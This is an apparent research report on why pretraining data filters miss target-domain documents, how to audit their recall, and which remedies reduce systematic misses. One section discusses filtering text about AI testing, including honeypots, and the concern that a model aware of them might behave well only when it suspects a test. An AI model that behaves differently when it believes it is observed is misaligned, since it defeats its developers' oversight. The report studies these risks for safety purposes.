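Results from tests about real people are hard to interpret because the answer may already be in the training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking where the Summer Olympics took place in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without reasoning. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer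 might have appeared together in training.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 married couples and birthplaces. They worded each fact in 30 ways and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on these facts. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included two-hop questions with their answers as examples. On the other 243, the models recalled each fact almost perfectly but answered two-hop questions no better than chance when they had to answer at once. They did well when they could write down the intermediate step.

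The researchers tried two ways to help the silent models, and neither raised accuracy. They stored the facts in the order in which the network would need them, and they trained the network to represent the wife's name internally halfway through the question. They speculate that a model learns to produce "Hay", the wife's name, as the answer to one question and to read it as the subject of another, and that the internal representation it uses for one doesn't work for the other. Writing the name down removes the difficulty, because the model then reads it like any other word.

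Silent reasoning did work in two other settings. Llama 3 8B could combine facts from the same training document, and it could combine an invented fact with one it had learned in pretraining, such as a fictional woman's favourite programming language and that language's real creator. In the second setting it was right about 20% of the time, although it recalled about 65% of the real facts when asked directly. This setting is closer to the situation of a filtered model, which has learned general biology thoroughly and would need to connect it to a few stray facts that the filter missed.

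More recent work gives mixed results:

- *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models succeed when the second step resembles combinations from their training and fail when it doesn't, even if they know both facts.
- *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that could not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop puzzle about birth years. The puzzle put all the facts in the prompt, so the models didn't even have to remember them.
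- *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) warns that controlled studies usually train a model only on the answers to its questions, while ordinary training covers every token, so their findings may not carry over.

The largest commercial models do much better. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a test with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Answering immediately, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4, released earlier in 2025, got 31% and 7%. The models had already learned these facts, probably from many documents each, so the results don't show what a model could do with facts that appeared only a few times in its training data. But they show that the failures of small models are a poor predictor of how the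 strongest ones perform.

### How much a model could reassemble

For most misuse, it matters little whether a model can combine facts silently, without writing out its reasoning. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer a difficult question, and even the models that failed the silent test could link separately learned facts when they reasoned in writing. If a filter leaves both the enzyme page and the page about cats in the corpus, the model can probably still work out that the painkiller is dangerous to cats.

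However, a two-hop question, such as where Russ's wife was born, specifies which facts to combine. A user who asks what to give a cat in pain doesn't mention an enzyme, so the model must think of it among thousands of other facts. None of these tests measures how well a model finds the relevant facts for itself. An expert who knows which question to ask would therefore get more from scattered evidence than a beginner would.

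Some facts also can't be reached by reasoning alone. General biology may imply that a drug is risky for cats, but the safe dose comes from experiments, as do most of the measurements and laboratory conditions that make a procedure work. Errors also accumulate over long chains of inference. If each step is right 90% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, all ten steps in a chain will be right about 35% of the time.

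Filtering experiments support the same conclusion, at least for small models. The strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on plenty of general biology but scored at chance on cloze questions about the target domain. It had 6.9 billion parameters and answered without writing out its reasoning, so a larger model might have done better. On present evidence, a capable model could probably infer conclusions a few steps from well-known facts, but there is little evidence that it could reconstruct a whole experimental subject from harmless text.

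### People and AI systems as targets

It is much more plausible that a model could reassemble filtered knowledge when nearly all text implies the target domain. Suppose a developer wanted a model that knew nothing about people. Removing every article that Wikipedia classifies as biography would leave history, politics, sport and music, which are also about people. Even a recipe implies that its readers have hands and get hungry. A token filter could hide every name and pronoun and still leave "waited nervously for the kettle to boil". GPT-3.5 needed about 5,000 distances to identify a city, whereas a web corpus contains many millions of clues to what people want, fear and believe. A developer would have to remove almost all of the corpus to get rid of those clues.

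Knowledge of AI systems is spread less widely than knowledge of people but more widely than knowledge of veterinary medicine. One reason developers might consider filtering it is that models may imitate what they read about AI. According to Treutlein and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and the models then answered in German without having seen an example. For this reason, Rathi and Radford suggest reducing the number of stories about misbehaving AI in training data. They cite *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper by Tice and colleagues whose subtitle states that "AI discourse causes self-fulfilling (mis)alignment".

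Rathi and Radford also mention filtering out information about how developers test and monitor their models, including honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave while its developers watch. A model that knew about honeypots might behave well only when it suspected a test. Rathi and Radford expect their results on medicine to extend to both uses of filtering, but tested neither.

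A filter would probably work much better on some of these targets than on others. The details of a particular honeypot appear in few documents, most of them plainly about AI safety, and would be hard for a model to guess. A filter could treat them much like any other technical subject. The fact that developers test AI systems at all would be far harder to hide, since news reports, company announcements and proposed laws all mention it. A model that has learned this, and how people test software and one another, could infer that it might be in a test now.

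The idea that an AI might turn against people is even more widespread. A filter could remove novels and film plot summaries about it, but jokes about robot overlords, school policies on chatbots and politicians' promises to keep AI under control are all meant for people who already know the story.

A language model also learns about AI from its own training. Developers train it to answer as an AI assistant, and *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a finding by Betley and colleagues that models can infer the behaviour they are being trained to display. The model could therefore still learn about itself even if a filter removed every mention of AI from the pretraining data.

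Changing how a model behaves may not require removing all the relevant text. Rathi and Radford write of "downsampling" stories about misaligned AI, which means keeping fewer of them. A model trained on ten thousand stories about helpful machines and a hundred about murderous ones can learn about both, but it may be less likely to imitate the murderous ones. If behaviour does depend on the balance of the text, a filter that misses some of the stories could still achieve most of the intended change. But a filter meant to keep a fact out of a model fails if the text it misses is enough to teach that fact.

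## How to find what a filter misses

High recall on a held-out test set is weak evidence that a filter has few blind spots. Developers usually create the test set by holding out part of the labelled data they collected to train the classifier. If that data contains no forum posts about poultry, the test set contains none either, so the filter can miss every such post and still have 98% recall on the test set.

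Reading the text that a filter removed shows only the filter's precision, so it can't show what the filter missed. Chen and colleagues looked through samples that their classifier had flagged and found that the samples matched the information they wanted to remove. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) checked a classifier that had scored more than a trillion tokens for harmful text. Of 975 documents the classifier had rated severe, the check confirmed 2.7% and found 61% benign. The paper drew both of its samples from documents above the classifier's threshold and acknowledges that it therefore did not measure misses.

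Other developers infer from a filter's design that it misses little. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter to catch text about AI, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers chose recall over precision, which they say gives them confidence that they removed most of the text about AI. They may well be right, but a filter can remove a lot of harmless text and still miss an entire category of the text it targets.

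### What a low benchmark score shows

O'Brien and colleagues say they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough documents would have been too hard. They infer that recall was "sufficiently high" because the filtered models scored near chance on questions about the target domain.

This is reasonable evidence against large misses across the whole domain. The team also tested whether the low scores instead came from filtering out practice with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap hardly changed.

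The inference is much weaker for a single subfield. The benchmark covers six topics, including virology and research on viral vectors, but the team reports overall scores. Suppose a filter misses everything about a subfield that supplies a twentieth of the cloze questions. The filtered model answers those questions as well as the unfiltered model did (36.34%) and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

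0.95 × 25% + 0.05 × 36.34% ≈ 25.6%

With 1,076 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by 1.3 points, so nobody could tell this model from one that knows nothing. If the missed subfield supplied a sixth of the questions, the expected score would be 26.9%, and the chance of a score as low as the strongly filtered model's 24.44% would be only about 4%. The published result is therefore some evidence against a blind spot as large as one of the six topics, but almost none against a smaller one.

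The benchmark and the filter also share a source. The papers used to build the filter came from a collection that includes papers behind the benchmark questions. A subject absent from that collection could be absent from the blocklist, the classifier's training data, its test set and the benchmark. The filter could then miss it completely without affecting any published score.

### Reading a random sample

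The most direct check is to read a random sample of the documents the filter passed. If a share *p* of these documents belongs to the target domain, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*. The last column of the table applies each rate to the roughly 375 million pretraining documents that the blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* passed.

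| Share of passed documents in the target domain | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Total missed among 375 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 375,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,750 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 375 |

A reader who spent one minute on each of 300,000 documents would need about two and a half years of full-time work and would find three target documents on average, too few to show what the misses have in common. The 3,750 missed documents could still do damage. If they all covered one subfield with 50 facts and each stated one fact, each fact would appear in the training data 75 times on average.

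Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. For a filter that passes 375 million documents, that margin is 7.5 million documents. Even if none of the 2,399 belonged to the target domain, the filter could still have missed about 470,000. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) warns that such small samples can misleadingly suggest perfect recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

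Experts' impressions of how much a search has found are no substitute for measuring it. *FOMO* (Roitblat, 2021) recounts a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers kept searching until they believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found 20%. People also miss relevant documents that they read. In a later comparison that Roitblat co-wrote, two teams of human reviewers reached recall of only 49% and 54%. A reader who recognizes half of the target documents would have to read twice as many documents for the same chance of finding one, about 600,000 instead of 300,000.

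A language model can read the sample far more cheaply than people can. But if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, somebody has to check about 3,000 false alarms to find the three real misses. The model may also share the filter's blind spots, especially if a similar model labelled the filter's training data.

Sampling is more efficient where target documents are common. If one in 100 of the passed pages from farming websites is about veterinary medicine, reading 300 of them is usually enough to find one. The classifier's scores are a less useful guide. Documents just below the threshold probably include many misses, but a classifier that doesn't recognize a subfield may give its documents very low scores. An expert can search for these directly. For example, a vet could search the passed text for "milk fever" or "grass staggers". *ESCAPE* (2023) cites several studies in which well-designed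 crowdsourcing found problems that automatic methods had missed.

Roitblat argues that lawyers worry too much about missed documents, because the documents they find usually cover the same topics as the ones they miss. He tested this on 1,676 social-media messages that expressed prejudice, which software had sorted into 100 topics. A classifier missed 318 messages, but all 100 topics appeared among the messages it caught.

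This argument does not apply to filters. A lawyer may need only one document on a topic, but a language model trains on every document the filter misses. In Roitblat's test, a topic with 17 messages counts as found even if the classifier caught one and missed 16. So a developer who finds documents from every subfield in the removed text doesn't know the filter's recall on any of them.

### Comparing two detectors

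Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch have tags. A developer can do the same with two detectors. If the first flags *n*₁ target documents, the second flags *n*₂ and both flag *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

The Lincoln–Petersen estimator estimates a detector's recall as the share of a second detector's catches that the first also caught. According to *On the estimation of population size* (2017), it assumes that the two detectors catch documents independently. Filters that share a blind spot violate this assumption.

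Suppose 200 of 1,000 target documents are in a blind spot that both detectors share, and each detector independently catches 90% of the other 800.

| | 200 in the blind spot | 800 others | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first detector | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| Caught by the second detector | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| Caught by both | 0 | 648 | 648 |
| Caught by at least one | 0 | 792 | 792 |

The estimated total is 720 × 720 ÷ 648 = 800. The two detectors together seem to have caught 792 of 800 documents, or 99%, but they caught 792 of 1,000, or 79%. The estimate leaves out the entire blind spot because neither detector ever flags a document from it, so a larger corpus would not correct the error.

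A much milder dependence also biases the estimate. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulates three catches that each find about half of the population. The second finds 60% of the animals that the first found and 50% of the others. All three together find 87.5% of the population, but a method that assumes the first two are independent estimates 95.4%, which understates the missing share by more than half.

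The method is still useful as a warning. Two detectors are likely to share weaknesses, so it will usually overestimate recall, and a low estimate is therefore a clear sign of a problem. A second detector built from different labels, in several languages, would make the estimate more informative. The developer also needs to check which flagged documents belong to the target domain, because false positives would distort all the counts.

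Disease researchers can avoid the independence problem by drawing one of the samples at random. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) calls this an "anchor stream". For a filter, this means labelling a random sample of the unfiltered corpus and counting how many of its target documents the filter catches. If the target domain is 0.1% of the corpus, a sample of 100,000 documents will contain about 100 from that domain. Catching 95 of them would put the filter's overall recall between about 89% and 98%. But only about five of the 100 would concern a subfield that makes up 5% of the domain, too few to reveal much about a blind spot there.

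### Testing slice by slice

A stratified test set includes a fixed number of target documents from each language, format and subfield, so that even rare slices have enough examples to measure recall. If the filter catches all 60 documents from a slice, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall there is at least 95%. Severe blind spots can be found with far fewer documents. If recall on a slice is 50%, a sample of five documents has a 97% chance of including at least one that the filter misses.

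Combinations of features are harder to cover. Ten languages, five formats and 20 subfields make 1,000 combinations, so testing 60 documents from each would take 60,000 documents. Testing the features separately could take as few as 1,200, because one document can count towards a language, a format and a subfield. But this smaller test could easily miss a failure that occurs only on Portuguese forum posts about poultry.

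The results also need reweighting before they can be used to estimate overall recall. *RARE* (2026), which describes a test for search systems, reports an audit of a language model that filtered unsuitable items out of the test. Eight researchers judged 480 items, drawn evenly from three subject areas and from the items the model had passed and rejected. At the first filtering stage, the model had rejected 69 of the 77 unsuitable items in the sample, a recall of 89.6% before reweighting.

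That figure holds for a sample in which half the items were rejected. Of the 120 rejected items, 57.5% were unsuitable, compared with 6.7% of the 120 passed items. If the model rejected only 10% of all items at these rates, its recall would be

0.1 × 0.575 ÷ (0.1 × 0.575 + 0.9 × 0.067) ≈ 49%

A pretraining filter also passes far more documents than it removes, so the same mistake could make its recall look much too high.

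A developer can test the effect of form alone by planting documents in the corpus. For example, the developer takes a chapter of a veterinary textbook and prepares a Portuguese translation, a plain-language summary, a table of its measurements and a short program that uses them. The developer adds all the versions to the corpus before filtering and records which ones the filter removes. Because the facts are the same, a difference in recall must come from the language, wording or format. If the versions are added as web pages, they also test the software that extracts the text. After the test, the developer deletes any versions the filter missed.

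Published studies of pretraining filters don't seem to report such a test. The test's main weakness is that planted documents may be easier to recognize than natural ones. For example, a machine-translated textbook keeps the original's order and technical vocabulary, and a Portuguese farmer would use neither. Like any stratified test, it also covers only the slices somebody thought to include.

### Automatic slice discovery

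Slice discovery methods search for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly, so nobody has to name the groups in advance. *Domino* (2022) defines a problem slice as one where the model performs worse than on all other examples by more than a chosen margin. Most methods search the examples' embeddings for such slices. As *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains, GEORGE clusters the examples within each class, while Spotlight looks for dense regions where the model's error is high. Domino groups examples with similar mistakes and then describes each group in words.

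These methods need correctly labelled examples. They can show, for example, that 40 known misses are mostly spreadsheets, but they can't find misses in unlabelled text that the filter passed. A developer could use them to look for patterns in a stratified test set, or in the misses from an audit once there are enough of them. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), researchers have tested them mainly on images and a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

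The groups these methods find can also be misleading. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding by Johnson and colleagues that a model often does badly on the discovered group but not on the whole slice that the group seems to represent. For example, a method might group ten missed posts about horses even though the filter catches nearly all posts about horses. The developer should therefore collect new examples of the suspected slice and measure recall on them.

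Human labels can make the search more efficient. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had software choose which online comments a person should label as inside or outside a slice. For the slice of comments that drew a "disagree" reaction, their best setup reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 labels out of 12,504. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common the slice was. If it contained 15% of the comments, a program that put no comments in it would be 85% accurate.

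In another setup, a few hundred labels were enough to recognize comments about women or Christians accurately, but fewer than 1,000 labels hardly improved accuracy on the "disagree" and "sad" slices. The researchers suggest that slices with shared vocabulary are easier to identify. A missed subfield with its own technical terms should therefore be easier to map than veterinary advice in everyday words. The experiment used known slices, so it did not test whether the method could find unsuspected ones.

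### Testing models by subfield

A developer can also train a small model on the text that passes the filter and compare it with one trained on the unfiltered corpus. If filtering greatly reduces the model's knowledge of cattle, pigs and horses but not of poultry, the filter probably has a blind spot for poultry. This check measures what a model learns from the missed text, and it can reveal a blind spot that nobody would have thought to cover in a test set of documents.

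The small model must score high enough without filtering for filtering to lower its score. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that benchmarks were uninformative for their models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, because even the unfiltered ones did too badly. In early experiments, 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary web text also did poorly, so the researchers switched to educational pages. With a smaller model, a developer could instead measure prediction error separately for each subfield and look for subfields where filtering raised it unusually little.

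Questions measure factual knowledge more directly, but each subfield needs enough of them. Dividing the 1,076 cloze questions in *Deep Ignorance* among 20 subfields would leave about 54 each, and luck alone would typically move a subfield's score by six points. The unfiltered model was only 11 points above chance, so even a subfield the filter missed entirely would barely stand out. If the unfiltered model had scored 80%, 54 questions would be enough to make the same blind spot obvious.

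Passing such a test doesn't show that a larger model would also lack the knowledge, because larger models can learn from fewer exposures. The questions should also be in every language in the corpus, since a model may recall a fact only in the language in which it learned it.

A model's answers are a poor guide to which documents it trained on. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) searched the full training corpus of an open model, OLMo 2, for a passage from each of a set of well-known maths problems. It then gave Olmo 3, the successor model, the first 60% of each problem to see whether it would reproduce the rest. One similarity measure flagged 1 of the 28 problems whose passage the researchers had found in a large web collection, but 16 of the 163 whose passage they had found in neither of the collections they checked. The researchers think most of the flagged problems were predictable. The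 two models' training data also differ, so a close match was never guaranteed.

### Tracing answers back to documents

Data attribution traces a model's outputs back to the training data that influenced them. Influence functions, one such method, estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training example had been given more or less weight. If a filtered model can still answer questions about poultry diseases, a developer could use influence functions to rank the training documents by their effect on those answers, then read the highest-ranked ones. This could reveal a handbook that the filter missed, in a language or format nobody had thought to test.

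Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions to find the training examples that contribute most to harmful capabilities, but they report no results. Influence can vary a great deal between tokens in the same document, according to work by Grosse and colleagues that Rathi and Radford cite. Measuring influence token by token might therefore reveal a single veterinary paragraph in a novel, which a score for the whole novel could hide.

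Attribution depends on the questions the developer asks, so it can't reveal a blind spot for poultry if none of the questions are about poultry. Lucky guesses are another problem, because tracing them would lead to irrelevant documents. Questions without answer options would help, because the model is much less likely to guess the correct answer.

Even when the model really knows the answer, the most influential documents may be ordinary biology pages that the filter was right to keep.

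## How to reduce systematic misses

A developer who has found a blind spot can label some documents from it and retrain the classifier. Blind spots that nobody has found need a more general remedy. Some remedies make the filter catch more, while others limit what the model learns from the documents that get through. Several work well on random misses, but on systematic ones they work much less well or their effect is unknown.

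### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold catches target documents that scored just below the old one. Glarou and Jaggi measured the effect on a classifier for medical web pages:

| What the classifier flags | Medical documents caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring documents, up to 5% of the corpus | 51% | 94% |
| Documents above the threshold with the best F1 | 85% | about 72% |
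| Highest-scoring documents, up to 20% of the corpus | 99% | 45% |

The precision in the middle row follows from the classifier's F1 of 0.78. Moving from the middle row to the last removes 14 of every 15 misses, but more than half of the flagged documents are then not medical.

However, the language model Qwen3 30B labelled both the training documents and the test documents, so the 99% applies only to pages that Qwen labels as medical. Qwen's own F1 was 0.89 on 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand.

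A filter with a lower threshold can also miss documents that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, which removed 4.4 million documents from the final training collection, compared with 1.8 million at a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of zero would remove all 8.3 million documents with at least two blocklist terms, as the strong filter does. A relevant forum post that scored 0.001 would pass at both 0.5 and 0.0105, and a post with only one blocklist term would pass at all three thresholds.

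In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 521 million parameters on text filtered to remove medical content at a range of thresholds. Lowering the threshold, which removes more text, made the models worse at everything. But as the models grew, it also brought them closer to the ideal of knowing everything except medicine. Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves enough text on other subjects for a large model to learn them. They conclude that even a poor classifier can make a good filter, given a low threshold and enough computation.

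This reasoning works against the developer when the filter has a blind spot, because a model that can learn harmless subjects from the little text that remains can also learn a missed subfield. Strict filtering also increases that subfield's share of the training data. If a filter removes half of the corpus but no documents about poultry, poultry's share doubles. If the developer then repeats the remaining text to keep the training run the same length, the model trains on each poultry document twice as often.

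A filter removes the most harmless text when it removes whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in them were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter strict enough to catch every passing mention of medicine would have to remove all of them.

### Wider training data

Adding new kinds of documents to the classifier's training data is a more direct remedy, and it takes fairly little computation. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter added 0.83% to the computation of a training run, and about half of that went to generating synthetic text. Generating ten times as much text would add about 4%, or less for a larger model.

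Rewriting a document changes its form but not its subject. Rewriting a paper about cattle as a forum post, a spreadsheet and a short program may help a classifier recognize cattle diseases in those formats, but it teaches the classifier nothing about poultry. Covering poultry requires new source documents, and the table of contents of a veterinary textbook could serve as a checklist of subfields.

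Balancing the examples would also help keep the classifier from judging documents by their style. *Deep Ignorance* would have needed another 27,226 harmless rewrites to balance the rewritten documents, and more weight on the target-domain web pages to balance the web pages.

Another precaution against shortcuts is to leave the encoder unchanged and train only a linear classifier on top of it. Rathi and Radford did this to avoid shortcuts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues retrained the whole encoder.

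The encoder's training data can also be too narrow. Rathi and Radford trained one small encoder on educational web pages and another on an equal mixture of those pages and medical papers. With the papers, the classifier's F1 rose from 0.830 to 0.834 on a test set that was about three-quarters academic papers, but fell from 0.880 to 0.877 on web pages. Both differences are tiny, and neither suggests that adding papers helps a classifier recognize medicine on the web.

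### Translating documents or training examples

For text in other languages, a developer can translate each document into English before classifying it. A model with *P* parameters needs about 2*P* operations for each token it reads or writes, and training takes about 6*P* per token. Suppose a translator with 1 billion parameters handles the 5% of a corpus that isn't in English, and the corpus will train a model with 7 billion parameters. Translation then adds

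(4 × 1 × 0.05) ÷ (6 × 7) ≈ 0.5%

to the computation. If half of the corpus needs translating, it adds about 5%.

Alternatively, the developer can translate the classifier's training examples and train it on all the languages. Translating the 198,184 examples from *Deep Ignorance* into 20 languages would produce about 4 million documents, roughly 1% of the number in the main pretraining corpus. The developer could also translate the 6,178 blocklist terms at almost no cost and have specialists check the translations.

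Either method should help with a systematic miss. A good translation of a popular German article on laminitis contains the words that an English filter detects. But translation errors may be most common in specialist vocabulary, which the filter relies on most. A translator might leave "fourbure" (laminitis) in French or translate it as the wrong disease.

Translated examples also keep the subject matter of the English originals, so a classifier trained on them could still miss a disease that only Portuguese farmers write about. Translating the farmers' posts into English wouldn't help either, unless the English classifier already recognized the disease. No published work on filters for hazardous subjects seems to report recall with and without translation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

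### A second classifier built from different data

A developer who is willing to lose more harmless text can add a second classifier instead of lowering the first one's threshold. Either classifier can then remove a document on its own. Suppose a filter misses 100 of the 1,000 veterinary documents it should remove. Twenty scored just below the threshold, and the other 80 are forum posts that the classifier confidently scored as harmless. The table compares three remedies, using invented numbers.

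| Remedy | Near misses recovered | Forum posts recovered | Misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 18 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 82 |
| Second classifier with the same blind spot | 14 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 86 |
| Second classifier trained on forum posts too | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 | 30 |

The classifier in the last row catches only 70% of the documents in each group, but it helps far more than the lower threshold because it misses different documents. To get a classifier that misses different documents, a developer should change the sources and the labels. A larger classifier trained on the same labels is likely to miss many of the same documents.

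Researchers could fairly easily test how much changing the labels reduces misses. Rathi and Radford built a medical classifier for a collection of educational web pages using labels from Claude. Glarou and Jaggi built one for the same collection using labels from Qwen and a different encoder. Experts could label a sample of those pages to see whether the two classifiers miss the same ones.

### Learning from weak labels

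A classifier can become better than the labels it trains on. Rathi and Radford had a small classifier label half of the training set for a larger one, and the larger one surpassed its labels when classifying tokens but not when classifying documents.

In a related test, each token inherited the label of the document or sentence that contained it. Training token classifiers on these crude labels instead of token-level labels made the classifiers only slightly worse and the filters built from them slightly less effective.

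One likely reason is that many mistakes in crude labels cancel out. The word "the" gets a medical label in medical pages and a non-medical label elsewhere, so the classifier learns that it is uninformative. A document classifier has fewer labels to average over. Half of the training set was about 64,000 documents, compared with about 4 million tokens.

An inherited gap would not cancel out in this way. If the smaller, weaker classifier never flags text about poultry, every poultry page in the larger classifier's training data has the wrong label. The experiment didn't test this, because both classifiers' examples came from the same mixture of documents, so the smaller one's examples weren't missing any particular subfield.

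A token classifier might recover part of a missing subfield. Words such as "infection" and "dose" have the wrong label in poultry pages but the right one in cattle pages, so the classifier could learn to flag them everywhere, although it would probably still miss the names of poultry diseases. For a document classifier, each poultry page is a single example with one wrong label. Researchers could test this directly by labeling every page about heart disease as harmless and measuring how much of the subject a larger classifier recovers.

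### Whether absorption covers blind spots

Selective gradient masking confines what a model learns about the target domain to parameters that the developer later deletes. In experiments by Shilov and colleagues, it greatly reduced what models learned from Spanish stories that had been left unlabelled. The researchers chose those stories at random, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. The experiments didn't test text unlike the labelled examples, so any conclusion about such text is inferred from how the method works.

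Absorption works only if the reserved parameters help predict the missed text. If they have learned about animal diseases from English papers, they may help predict an English forum post about a sick hen, because the two share many words and ideas. They would probably help much less with a Portuguese post or a table of measurements. The prediction error would then stay high, and the rest of the network would learn to reduce it. Absorption should therefore be weakest for the text the classifier is most likely to miss.

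How the developer groups the documents could matter even more. In the Spanish experiment, every missed story went into the uncertain group, where the reserved parameters stay on. But a document from a blind spot could easily end up in the retain group, because the classifier may be confident and wrong. The model trains on that group with the reserved parameters off, so absorption could not happen and the rest of the network would learn the document.

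Shilov and colleagues put a random quarter of the English stories in the retain group. Suppose a quarter of the missed Spanish had gone there too, with a leakage of 1, while the rest leaked at the measured rate of 0.007. The overall leakage would be roughly

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.007 ≈ 0.26

which is about 36 times as high as the measured rate. A developer could avoid this by filling the retain group only with sources that people have checked and treating everything else as uncertain.

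The experiment on Wikipedia biology is closer to real use because the missed passages came from a real classifier's errors. In this experiment, masking did better than filtering and slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. But almost all the missed biology was in English encyclopedia articles, so the experiment did not test a new language or format.

### Suppressing the target domain during pretraining

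Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses documents that the filter removed. The model trains on the filtered corpus as usual, but after every 50 steps it takes one step on a batch of the most clearly medical documents. This step changes the parameters so that the model predicts the text less well. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

The two kinds of step update the same model parameters but keep separate running averages of past gradients, which the training procedure uses to choose the next update. Sharing these averages made the model far worse at biology and no harder to retrain on medicine.

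The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The amounts are relative to a model protected only by document filtering.

| Model size (parameters) | Token filtering | Document filtering plus DETER |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| 224 million | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| 521 million | 1.5 times | 14 times |
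| 1.03 billion | 2.2 times | 20 times |

The trend is encouraging, although the researchers pretrained each model only once and used slightly different settings for the largest. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, since the largest model caught up after training on medical text equal to about 0.01% of its pretraining data.

The harm spread beyond the suppressed text, which is the more important result for missed documents. The suppressed documents were educational web pages and included only about half of the medical pages that the annotator recognized, yet the models also became worse at predicting research papers and the answers to medical exam questions. With suppression, the largest model's error on medical answers was 4.09 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.27 higher with filtering alone. On biology questions, the increases were 0.59 and 0.44.

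This is good evidence that suppression can carry over from one format to another, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to a missed subfield, which the researchers did not test. If the classifier doesn't recognize poultry diseases, perhaps none of the suppressed documents will mention them, while the model learns about them from the missed documents throughout pretraining. Choosing the highest-scoring documents could make this worse, since they are probably the most similar to the classifier's training examples.

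In one experiment, a 113-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered corpus, so it could learn from medical documents while suppression counteracted that learning. Suppression still made the model harder to retrain, but combining it with filtering worked much better. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that a larger model could accommodate both signals and keep its medical knowledge despite suppression.

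A developer could suppress a wider range of documents to try to cover more subfields. But the model would then lose each harmless document the classifier flags and also train against it. Suppression that weakens the model in a missed subfield may also weaken it in subjects the developer wants to keep. Among the biology papers in the tests, the model's performance fell most on those in fields close to medicine. Suppressing only the medical tokens reduced the harm to biology but made the model easier to retrain.

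### Tagging flagged text instead of deleting it

A developer can also keep flagged documents and put a marker in front of each one. The model learns to associate the marker with that kind of text, and the developer later prompts it to write as if the marker were absent. According to Glarou and Jaggi, Korbak and colleagues (2023) found this kind of training, which conditions the model on human preferences, particularly effective at steering models away from undesirable behaviour.

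Tagging flagged documents instead of deleting them makes false positives less harmful, because the model can still learn from a harmless document tagged by mistake. The developer can therefore set a lower threshold for flagging. But a document the classifier misses gets no tag, so the model learns it as ordinary text, just as it would if the developer deleted flagged documents.

Misses could do more harm when flagged documents are tagged than when they are deleted, because the model still trains on the tagged documents. If 100 documents state a fact and the classifier misses five, the model sees the fact five times under deletion and 100 times under tagging. The missed documents could then teach the model to use that knowledge in untagged text. Suppose the classifier catches veterinary handbooks but misses forum posts. The model learns from the posts that people discuss animal diseases in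 untagged text, and when someone asks a question in the style of a forum, it may answer with facts from the handbooks.

Even with perfect recall, tagging would be a weak safeguard for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can supply the marker. This expectation is based on reasoning and has not been measured.

### Refusal training on a filtered model

Training a model to refuse questions about the target domain could catch some of what the filter missed. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. On new health questions, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

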